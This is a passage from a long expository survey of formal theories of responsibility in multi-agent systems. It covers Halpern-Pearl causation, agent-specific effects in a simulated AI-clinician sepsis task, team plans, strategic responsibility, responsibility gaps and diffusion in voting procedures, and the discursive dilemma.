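The answer depends on what the assassin could see. If he could not have watched the bodyguard and would have poisoned the wine anyway, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. The bodyguard's choice would be a cause under all three definitions.

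The new definition still gives some odd results. In a variant that Halpern discussed, the assassin poisons the coffee only if the bodyguard has already added an antidote. The bodyguard adds the antidote, the assassin adds the poison, and the victim survives. The antidote is a cause of survival under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, and also under the new one with the poisoning as the contingency, although the assassin would not have added poison without it. Here a ranking of normality does help, because it can exclude the abnormal situation in which the assassin poisons coffee that contains no antidote. Triantafyllou and Singla allow for adding such a ranking.

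### The card-game experiment

Triantafyllou and Singla tested how often the older definitions violate the two requirements in a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Each of four players starts with cards numbered from 1 to N. In every round, the players see a prize card and each play one card at the same time. The team with the higher total wins the value of the prize. The two agents under study played against two opponents who chose their cards partly at random. For each N from 4 to 8, Triantafyllou and Singla analyzed 50 games that the agents did not win. They considered only causes that, together with their contingencies, involved at most four actions.

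The outcome of even a simple game can have many causes. In one five-round game, the prizes came up in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, all four players matched every prize, and the game ended in a 0–0 draw. The new definition gave 19 combinations of a cause, an alternative action and a contingency. For example, the first agent could have won the game for its team by opening with a 1 instead of a 5. The team would have lost the first prize, but the opponents play lower cards when they are ahead.

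The two agents took 12 actions in total in each six-round game. In most of these games, the causes under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition included at least two actions that failed the eligibility requirement, and those under the but-for test included at least three. Most games had at least 13 causes under the modified definition, of which four or more failed the minimality requirement. Requiring the contingency to be as small as possible removed many, but not all, of the minimality failures.

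The experimenters then corrected these violations and recalculated each agent's degree of responsibility. The largest total change in the two agents' degrees in any one game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the formula, where 100% is equivalent to one agent going from no responsibility to full responsibility. With Chockler and Halpern's formula, correcting for minimality changed the result in only one of the 250 games, although this formula was the most sensitive to corrections for eligibility.

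The experiment shows that the choice of definition can matter a great deal in practice. It can't show that the older definitions are wrong, because it tests them against requirements drawn from the assassin and bodyguard cases. Someone who thinks the bodyguard did help cause the death would not consider every violation an error.

### Avoiding responsibility by being ready to err again

Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, an agent can lower its degree of responsibility by being ready to repeat a harmful act. If an assassin poisons the water at the first chance and would not have tried again, his degree of responsibility is 1, because his action was decisive by itself. If he would have tried again, his action is decisive only in a contingency that removes the second attempt, so his degree falls to 1/2 for the same murder.

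Triantafyllou and Singla fix this by leaving an agent's own actions in the contingency out of the count, so the assassin has degree 1 either way. They still count other agents' actions, so if a second assassin had been waiting to poison the water in case the first did not, the first assassin's degree would be 1/2. This makes sense if the two do not know each other, but it means an assassin can still halve his degree by hiring a backup.

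### How much of an effect passes through other agents

An early action can change an outcome directly or by changing what other agents do. Suppose an AI system recommends a treatment for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override the recommendation. The AI recommends treatment C, the clinician accepts, and the patient dies. A counterfactual run shows that the patient would probably have lived if the AI had recommended treatment E. This may be because E is the better treatment, or because E is so clearly wrong that the clinician would have overridden it and chosen a treatment better than either.

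To tell these explanations apart, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, compare three runs:

1. In the actual run, the AI recommends C.
2. In the counterfactual run, the AI recommends E and everyone reacts.
3. In the mixed run, the AI recommends C and takes its other actual actions, but the clinician acts as in the second run.

The difference in outcome between the mixed run and the actual run is the clinician-specific effect, the part of the effect that passes through the clinician. An older method calculates the clinician's reactions while keeping the AI's later actions as they actually were, which can miss part of the clinician's influence. For example, if the clinician looks only at the patient and ignores the AI's recommendations, the older method gives an effect of zero, even when a different first treatment would have changed the patient's condition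 and therefore the clinician's later decisions.

The effect cannot be calculated from data alone, so the method needs an assumption about noise. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity, meaning that the possible values of each variable have an order and that more noise never produces a lower value. The modeler must choose the order. In a test with six agents moving through a graph, where the experimenters knew the true effects, some wrong orders led to large errors, although reversing the correct order did little harm. In the sepsis simulation, the main results were much the same with five other sets of orders chosen at random.

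The clinician in that simulation was a program, and the experimenters could set how much it trusted the AI. They examined 9,197 alternative actions in failed treatments, each of which would have raised the chance of avoiding the patient's death by at least 0.8. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's actions in this group had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In these cases, most of the apparent effect of the AI's choice came from the clinician's reaction. When the clinician always accepted the AI's advice, the clinician-specific effect fell to zero, but the older method could still give a positive effect.

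### Splitting the whole effect

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, extend this idea to divide an action's total effect between all the later agents and the environment. In one simulated case, the patient's treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. The method again uses three runs:

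| Run | Treatment at step 10 | Later actions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | ventilation | as they were | 0 |
| Mixed | ventilation | as they would have been after the drugs | 0.374 |
| Counterfactual | drugs | everyone reacts | 0.82 |

The increase from the first run to the second is the part of the total effect that passes through what the clinician and the AI would have done later, and it makes up 45.6% of the total. The remaining 54.4% passes through the patient's condition. If this second part were measured instead by changing the treatment and holding everyone's later actions fixed, the two parts would not always add up to the total.

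Triantafyllou and colleagues then use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part of the effect between the AI and the clinician. In this case, the AI's later reactions account for 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician's later reactions for about 19%. They suggest that a clinician who had never worked with this version of the AI could not be expected to predict its reactions. The clinician would then get 73.5% of the blame for the decision instead of all of it.

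The environment's part can also be divided among the later states. Each state's share depends on how much learning the chance outcome at that step would reduce uncertainty about this part of the effect. In the sepsis case, the patient's condition at step 13 accounted for nearly all of the environment's part, so anyone reviewing the case would want to know how the patient would have been doing at that step.

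The experimenters tested the division among agents on 8,728 alternative actions in the sepsis simulation. When they measured the clinician-specific and AI-specific effects separately, the sum differed from the combined effect by up to 95%. The Shapley value avoids this problem because its shares always add up to the total.

A second experiment shows a weakness in the method. Two agents collect and deliver objects in a grid, following instructions from a planner that runs on a language model. The experimenters forced one agent to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by sending it to a different destination. The method assigned all of the effect that passed through agents to the agent that carried the object and none to the planner, because the planner could affect the grid only through the other agents, and the method takes their actions as given. This makes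 sense for finding out whose actions changed the world directly, but it would also give no share of the effect to a manager who works only by giving orders, however much the orders mattered.

### Failed team plans

Much of this difficulty disappears if agents have fixed tasks and do not react to each other. In *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (2017), Alechina, Halpern and Logan consider a team plan that lists the tasks, who does each one and which must come first. They turn it into a causal model with a few simple equations. A task is enabled if earlier tasks have set up the conditions it needs and no other task has undone them. An agent performs a task if the task is enabled and the agent intends to do it. The plan succeeds if its goals hold at the end.

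In one example, a contractor must lay cables for traffic signals, and a second must then surface the road. If the first lays the cables but the second never surfaces the road, the second's degree of responsibility for the failure is 1.

Suppose the second contractor also had to do a preparatory job before the first could lay the cables, and nobody does any of the three tasks. The first contractor never had a chance to work, so we can't tell whether it would have done its job. If it was willing, the failure is due entirely to the second contractor's two missed tasks, and the first contractor's degree of responsibility is 0. If it was unwilling, all three missed tasks are part of the cause, so the first contractor's degree is 1/3 and the second's is 2/3.

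Averaging over these possibilities gives each contractor's degree of blame. If there is an even chance that the first contractor was willing, its degree of blame is 1/6 and the second's is 5/6. Alechina and colleagues suggest assuming that agents intended to do their tasks unless there is evidence against it, which would reduce the first contractor's blame to 0. This assumption protects agents who never had a chance to act, even those who would have failed.

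In this model, an agent's intention does not depend on what the others do, so the model can't represent the assassin who watches the bodyguard or a contractor who stays away because the others are late. If the first contractor had decided not to come only after seeing that the site was not ready, its absence would not meet the eligibility requirement and could not be part of the cause.

### The limits of computation

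This simplicity can make team plans much easier to analyze. In a general causal model, deciding whether an act is part of a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition is probably harder than any NP-complete problem, because the modeler has to find a suitable set of acts and also show that no smaller set would do. In a team plan, doing one more task at the right time never makes the plan fail, so checking a proposed cause is quick. Finding an agent's exact degree of responsibility can still be slow if there are several ways to prepare for a task.

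If there is only one way to prepare for each task, the degrees are easy to calculate. The plan needs every task, so the only cause of failure is the complete set of tasks that agents did not intend to do. If that set contains five tasks, each has degree 1/5, and an agent assigned two of them has degree 2/5.

When agents react to each other, there is no such shortcut, because changing one action can change every later decision. Triantafyllou and Singla searched all the alternatives in their card games, but this quickly becomes impractical. In the card game Euchre with ten cards per player, an exhaustive search can take more than 10 billion simulated steps for a single game. The tree search in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* found the exact degrees of responsibility in at most 420,000 steps. It saves time by skipping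 any set of actions that contains a smaller set already known to change the outcome, since the larger set cannot be minimal.

These results assume that the investigator knows the noise in the actual game. When the experimenters hid it, they drew ten possible versions that fitted the record, calculated the degrees for each and averaged them. In more than 75% of runs, the largest error in any agent's degree was at most 0.25. But in many games the search did not find the exact degrees, even with enough steps to solve most of the sampled versions. More computing power would not have helped, because the record did not contain enough information about how chance would have affected moves that nobody made.

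## Responsibility as the power to prevent an outcome

To work out what would have happened in a card game or a hospital, an investigator has to know how everyone else would have reacted. The investigator can avoid this problem by considering only what each agent had the power to guarantee. An agent has strategic responsibility for an outcome if at some point it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. To determine this, the investigator needs the rules of the decision and a record of who chose what, but not the agents' policies.

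### Frankfurt's principle

The definition comes from the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have acted differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects the principle with everyday excuses such as "I had no choice". Jiang and Naumov take the principle from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and interpret "could have done otherwise" to mean that the agent had a strategy that would have guaranteed a different outcome.

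In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argues against the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. He imagines that a man called Black wants Jones to do something, and will use a threat, a potion or hypnosis to make him do it, but only if he sees that Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt thinks he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black played no part in what happened. Frankfurt proposes the narrower excuse that people are not responsible for an act if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise.

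*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply. Black has to watch for a sign that Jones is about to change his mind, such as hesitation. Whether Jones gives that sign is up to him, so he still has a small alternative. This reply may save the original principle, but it doesn't help the strategic definition, because hesitating would not have let Jones prevent the outcome.

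Case B of the river, where either factory's waste is enough to kill the fish, resembles the story of Jones and Black. Factory 1 could not have saved the fish if Factory 2 was going to pollute anyway, but that is not why Factory 1 polluted. By Frankfurt's reasoning, Factory 2's waste is therefore no excuse for Factory 1, although it is a complete excuse under the strategic definition.

### Diffusion in case A, a gap in case B

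In case A, where it takes both factories to kill the fish, either could have saved them by holding back, so both are strategically responsible. When two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome, this is called a diffusion of responsibility. In case B, neither factory could have been sure of saving the fish, so neither is responsible, and there is a responsibility gap.

The gap in case B exists even when only one factory pollutes. Suppose Factory 1 pollutes and Factory 2 holds back. Factory 1 killed the fish by itself, and they would have lived if Factory 1 had held back too. But if the factories chose at the same time, Factory 1 had no strategy that would have saved the fish whatever Factory 2 did, so nobody is strategically responsible.

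Elections give a similar result. Each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6 in an 11–0 vote, and each winning voter has a degree of 1 in a 6–5 vote. No voter has strategic responsibility in either case, because none could have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the other ten did.

### Working backward through a decision

When a decision has several steps, one can find out who could guarantee what by starting at the end and working back, a method known as backward induction. For a given agent and result, the rules are:

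- At an end point, the agent can guarantee the result if it is the one that occurs there.
- Where the agent chooses, at least one option must lead to a point from which the agent can guarantee the result.
- Where somebody else chooses, every option must lead to such a point.
- Where several agents choose at once, the agent needs one action that works against every combination of the others' actions.

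*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) applies this method to US legislation, treating Congress as a single agent. Congress can reject a bill or pass it. If Congress passes it, the President can sign or veto it. After a veto, Congress can override it or let the bill die.

| Point in the procedure | Who can guarantee a law | Who can guarantee no law |
|---|---|---|
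| Congress votes after a veto | Congress | Congress |
| The President decides | Congress, the President | nobody |
| Congress first votes | Congress | Congress |

Suppose the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have guaranteed that the bill became law by signing it, and Congress could have done so by overriding the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure. In every other case, only Congress is responsible.

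*Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) uses the launch procedure for US Minuteman II missiles as an example in which agents choose at the same time. Only the President can authorize a launch, and two officers must then turn their keys simultaneously. The analysis works backward from the officers' step, where either officer can prevent a launch by leaving a key unturned, but neither can guarantee one. The President can also prevent a launch by withholding authorization, so all three are responsible if the missiles are launched.

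Now suppose the President authorizes a launch and one officer refuses to turn the key. No missile flies, but under the definition nobody is strategically responsible for this, not even the officer who refused, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch.

### When a procedure has no gaps

Naumov and Tao also studied which procedures have no gaps, whether the result is good or bad. Their theorem in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) covers yes-or-no decisions. A decision can take several steps, and agents can act at the same time within a step. All agents know what happened in earlier steps (perfect information).

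Under these conditions, a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every possible course of events passes through a point where one agent can guarantee whichever outcome it chooses, yes or no. This agent may differ between courses of events.

An elected dictatorship has no responsibility gaps, because an agent who could have guaranteed either result could have prevented the one that occurred.

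To see why no other procedure works, suppose a procedure has no gaps, but on one of its paths nobody ever controls both results. Somebody is responsible for the result at the end of this path, so at some point on it somebody could guarantee a result. Take the first such point, and suppose that agent *a* could guarantee a no there.

1. Let *a* use its strategy for a no. The result will be no whatever the others do. Since there are no gaps, somebody must have been able to guarantee a yes at some point.
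2. This can't have been before *a*'s strategy began, because nobody could guarantee anything until then. Afterwards it can only have been *a*, because nobody else can guarantee a yes while *a* can guarantee a no.
3. So *a*'s strategy always leads to a point where *a* can guarantee a yes as well. By switching at that point, *a* can get a yes whatever the others do.

Agent *a* therefore controlled both results when the strategy began, which contradicts the assumption that no agent did at any point on the path. The third step relies on perfect information, because *a* has to recognize when to switch.

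Case A is consistent with the theorem, even though somebody is always responsible when the fish die and neither factory controls both results. If both factories hold back, nobody is responsible for the fish's survival, because neither factory could have killed them alone, and the theorem counts this as a gap. Jiang and Naumov, who count only harmful outcomes, point out that many procedures then have neither gaps nor diffusion, so a designer who cares only about those outcomes has more freedom.

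### When a procedure has no diffusion

Naumov and Tao's results on diffusion apply to a narrower class of procedures, in which the agents act one at a time, each knows all earlier moves, and nothing depends on chance. These procedures can have more than two outcomes. Naumov and Tao prove that any such procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. If there are only two agents, it is a plain dictatorship, in which one agent can guarantee any of the outcomes from the start.

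The proof first simplifies the procedure by merging consecutive choices by the same agent and removing choices that make no difference, which doesn't change what anyone can guarantee. Suppose agent *a* can then either end the procedure with result X or pass it on to another agent, *b*, who makes the last choice. *b*'s options must include some result other than X. If *b* chooses that result, both agents are responsible, because *a* could have ended the procedure with X and *b* could have chosen differently.

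Diffusion also occurs if *a* can choose between a branch that allows some result and one that excludes it. If *a* takes the first branch and *b* then chooses that result, each could have prevented it. To avoid diffusion, whoever makes the last choice must therefore be able to choose any possible result, and so is a dictator at that point.

With two agents, the procedure can be seen as a race to gain this control first. In a finite game of this kind, with no draws and no hidden moves, one player can always force a win and can therefore guarantee any result from the start.

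Naumov and Tao illustrate these results with procedures from American history, including one from colonial Maryland, where the King could veto any bill the Assembly passed. They also invent a procedure with three agents, in which the Assembly sends a bill to either the Governor or the King. The Governor can return the bill to the Assembly for a final vote or pass it to the King, and whoever receives it last decides alone.

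| Procedure | Dictator from the start | Diffusion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles of Confederation, Congress alone | Congress | never | never |
| US Constitution | Congress | when Congress lets a vetoed bill die | never |
| Colonial Maryland | nobody | when a bill becomes law | when the Assembly rejects a bill |
| Invented three-agent procedure | nobody | never | never |
| Secret majority ballot, three or more voters | nobody | never | always |

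The diffusion theorem holds in only one direction, as the US Constitution shows. Its legislative procedure is an elected dictatorship by Naumov and Tao's formal definition, because Congress controls both results from the start, but the procedure still allows diffusion.

The secret ballot avoids diffusion without any dictator, elected or otherwise, but only because no voter can guarantee anything about the result, so nobody is ever responsible for it. The ballot doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only procedures where agents take turns.

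If three people vote aloud in turn instead, both problems can arise. Suppose the first votes yes and the other two vote no. The second could have secured a yes by agreeing with the first, and the third could have done so by breaking the tie the other way, so both are responsible for the no. But if the first two vote yes, nobody is responsible for the result, because none of the three could have guaranteed a no.

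### Changing the order and hiding information

When agents act in turn, the later ones have more information, which can close a gap. In case B, suppose Factory 2 knows what Factory 1 has done. If Factory 1 does not pollute and Factory 2 does, Factory 2 is responsible, because it could have been sure of saving the fish. But if Factory 1 pollutes first, the gap remains.

The order in which agents choose can greatly affect who is responsible. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team, Ann, Bob and Charles, who must send a woman and a man in costumes of the same color to an opening ceremony. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. They choose without consulting each other, all wear different colors, and the organizers disqualify them. Nobody is responsible, because no single choice could have guaranteed a match.

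If Ann chooses first, then Bob, then Charles, either man can match her. Both men are then responsible for a disqualification, so there is no longer a responsibility gap, but responsibility is diffused between them. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, while neither man could have guaranteed a match, so only she is responsible.

Choosing the order in which agents act doesn't always help. In the clemency example, where the board and the governor must both agree to spare the prisoner, the board usually decides first. If it refuses, a gap remains, because the governor can no longer save the prisoner and the board could not have done so alone. No order can remove diffusion that exists when agents act simultaneously, either. In case A, each factory can save the fish by holding back, whether it acts first or second.

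When agents lack information, researchers hold them responsible for an outcome only if they knew which action would prevent it. In 2017, two candidates for a council seat in Northumberland, England, tied and drew straws. In Naumov's version, one candidate holds a long and a short straw with only the ends showing, and the other draws the short one and loses. The loser could have won by drawing the long straw, but had no way of knowing which it was.

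Designers can also control responsibility by controlling what each agent knows. In one of Naumov's examples, three self-driving cars can each slow down or keep going, and they collide only if all three do the same. If they choose in turn and each knows the earlier choices, the second and third are both responsible for a collision. If the second car doesn't know what the first chose, it can't tell which action would prevent the collision, so only the third is responsible.

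Naumov considers hidden information a powerful tool for controlling the diffusion of responsibility, but an organization could misuse it. Managers could escape responsibility by making sure nobody told them what their staff were doing. To prevent this, the definition would need a rule about what people ought to have known, as with the doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warning.

Checking a procedure for gaps or diffusion can be difficult even when agents have full information and act in a fixed order. A complete table of outcomes doubles with each additional agent who has two options, so Jiang and Naumov describe procedures using logical formulas, which can be much shorter. Checking such a formula for diffusion is Π₂-complete and checking it for gaps is Π₃-complete, so both are probably harder than NP-complete problems. Checking that a procedure has neither is Π₂-complete, so it is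 probably easier than checking for gaps alone.

### Responsibility for the gap itself

Somebody may be responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for an outcome. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviewed. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If the chair never assigned it, no reviewer is responsible, but the chair is responsible for that lack of responsibility. They call this second-order responsibility.

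The same idea applies to case B when Factory 1 acts first. If it pollutes, nobody is responsible for the dead fish in the ordinary, first-order sense. But if it had not polluted, Factory 2 would have been responsible for any deaths. Factory 1 could therefore have prevented the gap, so it has second-order responsibility.

With more agents, there can also be a gap at the second order. Suppose three factories act in turn and the waste from any one is enough to kill the fish. If the first pollutes, nobody has first-order or second-order responsibility, but the first factory has third-order responsibility. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once in a fixed order, and some combination of their actions would have avoided the harm, somebody is responsible at order *n* or lower.

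An advantage of this method is that it can identify an individual where other methods identify a group. Suppose the first factory does not pollute and the other two do. Neither polluter alone could have guaranteed the fish's survival, but together they could have, so the pair is responsible under a group-based definition. Under the higher-order definition, only the second factory is responsible, because it would have left the third with full control if it had not polluted.

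The drawback is that the third factory also polluted, yet escapes responsibility only because it acted last. The same happens in the clemency case. If the board refuses first, it has second-order responsibility for the execution, while the governor has none, even if he would have refused too. If the governor had refused first, he would have had that responsibility and the board none. Higher-order responsibility therefore ensures that somebody has to answer for the outcome, but whether it is the right party depends on whether the order was a fair way to assign duties.

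### Groups that could have prevented the outcome

Another way to close gaps is to ask which groups had the power to prevent the outcome. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, define three kinds of responsibility for groups:

- **Forward responsibility.** From the start, the group had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did.
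- **Strategic backward responsibility.** At some point in the actual course of events, the group had such a strategy, given what its members knew.
- **Causal backward responsibility.** The group could have avoided the outcome by acting differently while everyone else kept to their own strategies, whether or not its members knew this.

A group counts as responsible only if it has no unnecessary members. Baier and colleagues then use the Shapley value to divide responsibility among the members. In case B, the two factories together are responsible in all three senses, and each gets a share of 1/2.

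They also prove that a group has forward responsibility exactly when it contains a group with strategic backward responsibility in every course of events that leads to the outcome, and no smaller group does. This result assumes that agents remember their own past moves and what they knew. In structural causal models, causal backward responsibility is equivalent to being a but-for cause.

One of their examples shows how these notions differ. Three accident victims each need help, and four bystanders arrive one after another. Each bystander can save one victim. Any three bystanders could save everyone, so all four have equal forward responsibility if someone dies.

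Suppose the first and third bystanders help, the second and fourth do not, and one victim dies. The fourth knew that two victims already had help and that the last would die unless she helped. Baier and colleagues assign her all the strategic responsibility. But by their definition, the second and third bystanders are also a responsible pair, because when the second arrived, those two could have guaranteed that everyone lived. Including this pair reduces the fourth bystander's share to 2/3 and gives 1/6 each to the second and third. Basing shares on what a group could have done can therefore assign responsibility to someone who helped, as the third bystander did.

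Causal responsibility also depends on what the others would have done. Suppose only the first bystander helps, but the fourth would have helped if the third had. The third could then have saved everyone by helping, while the second and fourth could have done so only together. The third bystander's share is 2/3, and the second and fourth get 1/6 each.

Baier and colleagues let only agents' decisions vary, not events such as whether a rock hits a bottle. They therefore treat Suzy and Billy alike even when Suzy's rock arrives first, whereas the Halpern-Pearl definition distinguishes them. They defend this with the example of two assassins who shoot at the same time without knowing about each other. Most people would blame both, even if physics determined whose bullet arrived first. That is a good reason to judge the assassins equally, but it doesn't show that both bullets killed the victim.

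### Active, passive and contributive responsibility

*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) distinguishes three other kinds of responsibility, which depend on what the agent did as well as what it could have prevented. All three apply only to avoidable outcomes.

An agent has active responsibility if its action guaranteed the outcome whatever the others did, which philosophers call "seeing to it that" something happens. It has passive responsibility if it could have prevented the outcome while the others' actions stayed the same. It has contributive responsibility if it belonged to a group whose actions together were enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without its own. This condition is close to the NESS test.

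| Agents choose at the same time | Strategic | Active | Passive | Contributive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, both pollute | both | neither | both | both |
| Case B, both pollute | neither | both | neither | both |
| Case B, only Factory 1 pollutes | neither | Factory 1 | Factory 1 | Factory 1 |
| Election won 6–5 | nobody | nobody | each winning voter | each winning voter |
| Election won 11–0 | nobody | nobody | nobody | every voter |

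Contributive responsibility is the only kind in the table that never leaves a gap. If an avoidable outcome occurs, everyone's actions together were enough for it. If we remove the unneeded actions one at a time, at least one action must remain, since the outcome was not inevitable. But contributive responsibility also produces the most diffusion.

Naumov counts agents as responsible if they have either strategic or active responsibility. This closes the gap in case B but leaves others. Suppose it takes 15 kilograms of waste to kill the fish, and three factories have 20, 10 and 10 kilograms. If the two smaller factories pollute at the same time and the large one does not, the fish die. Neither small factory is responsible in either sense, because neither guaranteed the deaths alone and neither could have guaranteed the fish's survival.

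*On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) proposes three measures of how much active, passive or contributive responsibility an agent has when agents act repeatedly. All three compare possible histories, which are sequences of states and actions. The proportional measure is the share of histories in which the relevant outcome occurs. The probabilistic measure weights each history by its probability. The entropy measure depends on how quickly the number of histories with that outcome grows as histories get longer.

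The entropy measure was introduced because probabilities can hide differences in difficulty over long periods. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success in each round. One task requires success in every round, and another requires it only once in every 100 rounds. As the number of rounds grows, the probability of completing either task falls to zero, although the second is far easier. The entropy measure gives 0.5 for the first task and 0.995 for the second.

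Mu and Oren tested the measures on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each agent cooperated with probability 0.75. The measures gave different results over time, so the choice of measure matters, but the game has no independently correct answer to judge them against.

### Is guaranteed prevention too strict?

Case B is a strong reason to think so. Only Factory 1 releases deadly waste, and the fish would have lived if it had not. Factory 2 might have polluted but didn't, and that hardly seems enough to clear Factory 1 of responsibility.

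Uncertainty about physical events causes a similar problem. In an example from Mu and Najib, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow and will collide unless at least one stops. Braking has a 0.8 chance of stopping the first car and a 0.4 chance of stopping the second. Neither brakes, and they crash. Neither car could have guaranteed avoiding the crash, so neither has strategic responsibility. The first car would have been responsible if its brakes had been certain to work, but even a one-in-a-million chance of failure would remove its responsibility completely.

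Mu and Najib instead measure how much each car's decision not to brake raised the probability of a crash. If both cars brake, the probability of a crash is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12.

| | Increase if the other car brakes | Increase if the other car does not brake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car does not brake | 0.12 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.64 |
| Second car does not brake | 0.12 to 0.2 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.24 |

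The first car gets more responsibility because it had a better chance of stopping. The two shares add up to 0.88, the avoidable part of the risk. This measure removes the sudden change from full responsibility to none. However, it requires the investigator to know the probabilities, while the strategic definition requires only the rules.

Committee votes are another difficult case, because a single member can almost never guarantee a result. Jiang and Naumov note that some philosophers therefore treat failing to take the most effective action available as grounds for responsibility, even if that action might not have worked.

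In other respects, the definition is too broad. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, but he is still strategically responsible for Tom's death because he had a strategy that guaranteed Tom's survival. The definition ignores how much an agent would have to sacrifice to prevent the outcome, and Naumov lists limits on this sacrifice among the possible refinements. Congress also counts as responsible for every law and every failed bill, however small its part in a particular decision. The power to prevent an outcome therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for blame.

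The power to guarantee prevention is more useful for designing procedures than for judging people afterwards. A designer may not know in advance how the participants will behave, so it is valuable to know who could stop a harmful result whatever the others do, even if this power is not the whole of moral responsibility.

### Is diffusion always bad?

Jiang and Naumov consider diffusion undesirable because it can lead to a circle of blame, as with the factories, or to the bystander effect, in which people do nothing because they expect someone else to act. They acknowledge that diffusion might seem beneficial, since it gives investigators more people to hold accountable.

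Strategic responsibility for a harm requires the power to prevent it, so a procedure avoids diffusion only if at most one person has that power on any path to the harm. In the missile launch, the President and both officers are responsible because each of them could have stopped it. Removing this diffusion would require taking the power to prevent a launch away from two of them. An engineer who adds an independent safety check to a machine and puts a second person in charge of it also creates diffusion, because that person gains the power to prevent the harm.

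Concentrating power also leaves everyone else without responsibility. Naumov suggests as a separate goal that each participant should be responsible in at least one possible outcome, so that all of them have a real stake in the decision. A plain dictatorship that avoids diffusion never meets this goal, because the dictator alone is responsible, whatever the outcome.

Whether diffusion does more harm than good depends on how people behave when they share the power to prevent something. If each of two officers has a 10% chance of wrongly turning the key, independently of the other, the chance that both do so is 1%, compared with 10% for a single officer. But if each officer relies on the other to refuse and therefore turns the key 40% of the time, the chance of an unauthorized launch rises to 16%, which is higher than with one officer.

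## Whether a group can be responsible when no member is

When a procedure leaves a responsibility gap, one response is to hold the group responsible even though none of its members is. Much of the debate over this response concerns one kind of committee vote.

### The discursive dilemma

A factory's three directors must decide whether to release the waste from its storage tank into the river. Under the company's rules, they vote on two questions rather than on the release itself, and the factory releases the waste if a majority answers yes to each.

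| | Is the tank nearly full? | Is the waste harmless to fish? | Should the factory release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Suppose a factory's three directors vote separately on whether its waste tank is nearly full and whether the waste is harmless, and the factory releases the waste if each question gets a majority of yes votes. Two directors think the tank is nearly full and two think the waste is harmless, so the factory releases it and the fish die, even though two of the three directors would keep the waste in the tank. Philosophers call this kind of conflict the discursive dilemma. Philip Pettit introduced it in 2001, and it is related to an older paradox in legal theory.

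Director A wanted the release, but when a group votes on one more question, it can reach a decision that no member wants. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, describe a hiring committee that votes on whether a candidate is a good researcher, a good teacher and a reliable administrator. Each of the three members thinks the candidate fails on a different point, so all three would reject her. But each point gets two votes out of three, so the committee invites her to an interview. In a similar case, Pettit concludes that no member is responsible for the decision.

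Pettit's conclusion depends on the idea that people who answer honestly and oppose the result have done nothing wrong. The tests from earlier sections do not settle whether he is right. Each director's vote is a but-for cause of the release. If B had answered no about the tank, or C had answered no about the waste, the factory would have kept the waste. No director is strategically responsible, because any two could always have outvoted the third, but that is true of every majority vote.

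### List and Pettit on group agents

Even if no member is responsible, it does not follow that the group is. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, imagines a stampede in a town center that injures people, although the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved reasonably. He thinks that nobody is responsible for this, including the crowd, just as nobody is responsible for a natural disaster. A group has to be the right kind of thing to bear responsibility. The case for this that List developed with Pettit has three premises:

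1. Some organized groups are agents in their own right.
2. Some of these groups meet the conditions for responsibility.
3. Their responsibility is not just the responsibility of their members.

List defines an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are, goals for how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on its goals in line with its beliefs. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations often treat states as players in a game. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that if we cannot explain a group's behavior without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talk of a group's beliefs was only a metaphor for what all or most of its members believe. List allows that this may be right about a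 loose group such as the industrial working class. But it does not fit the factory's board well, because the board acted on a conclusion that most of its members rejected. List's definition is easy to meet, since he thinks even a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting it.

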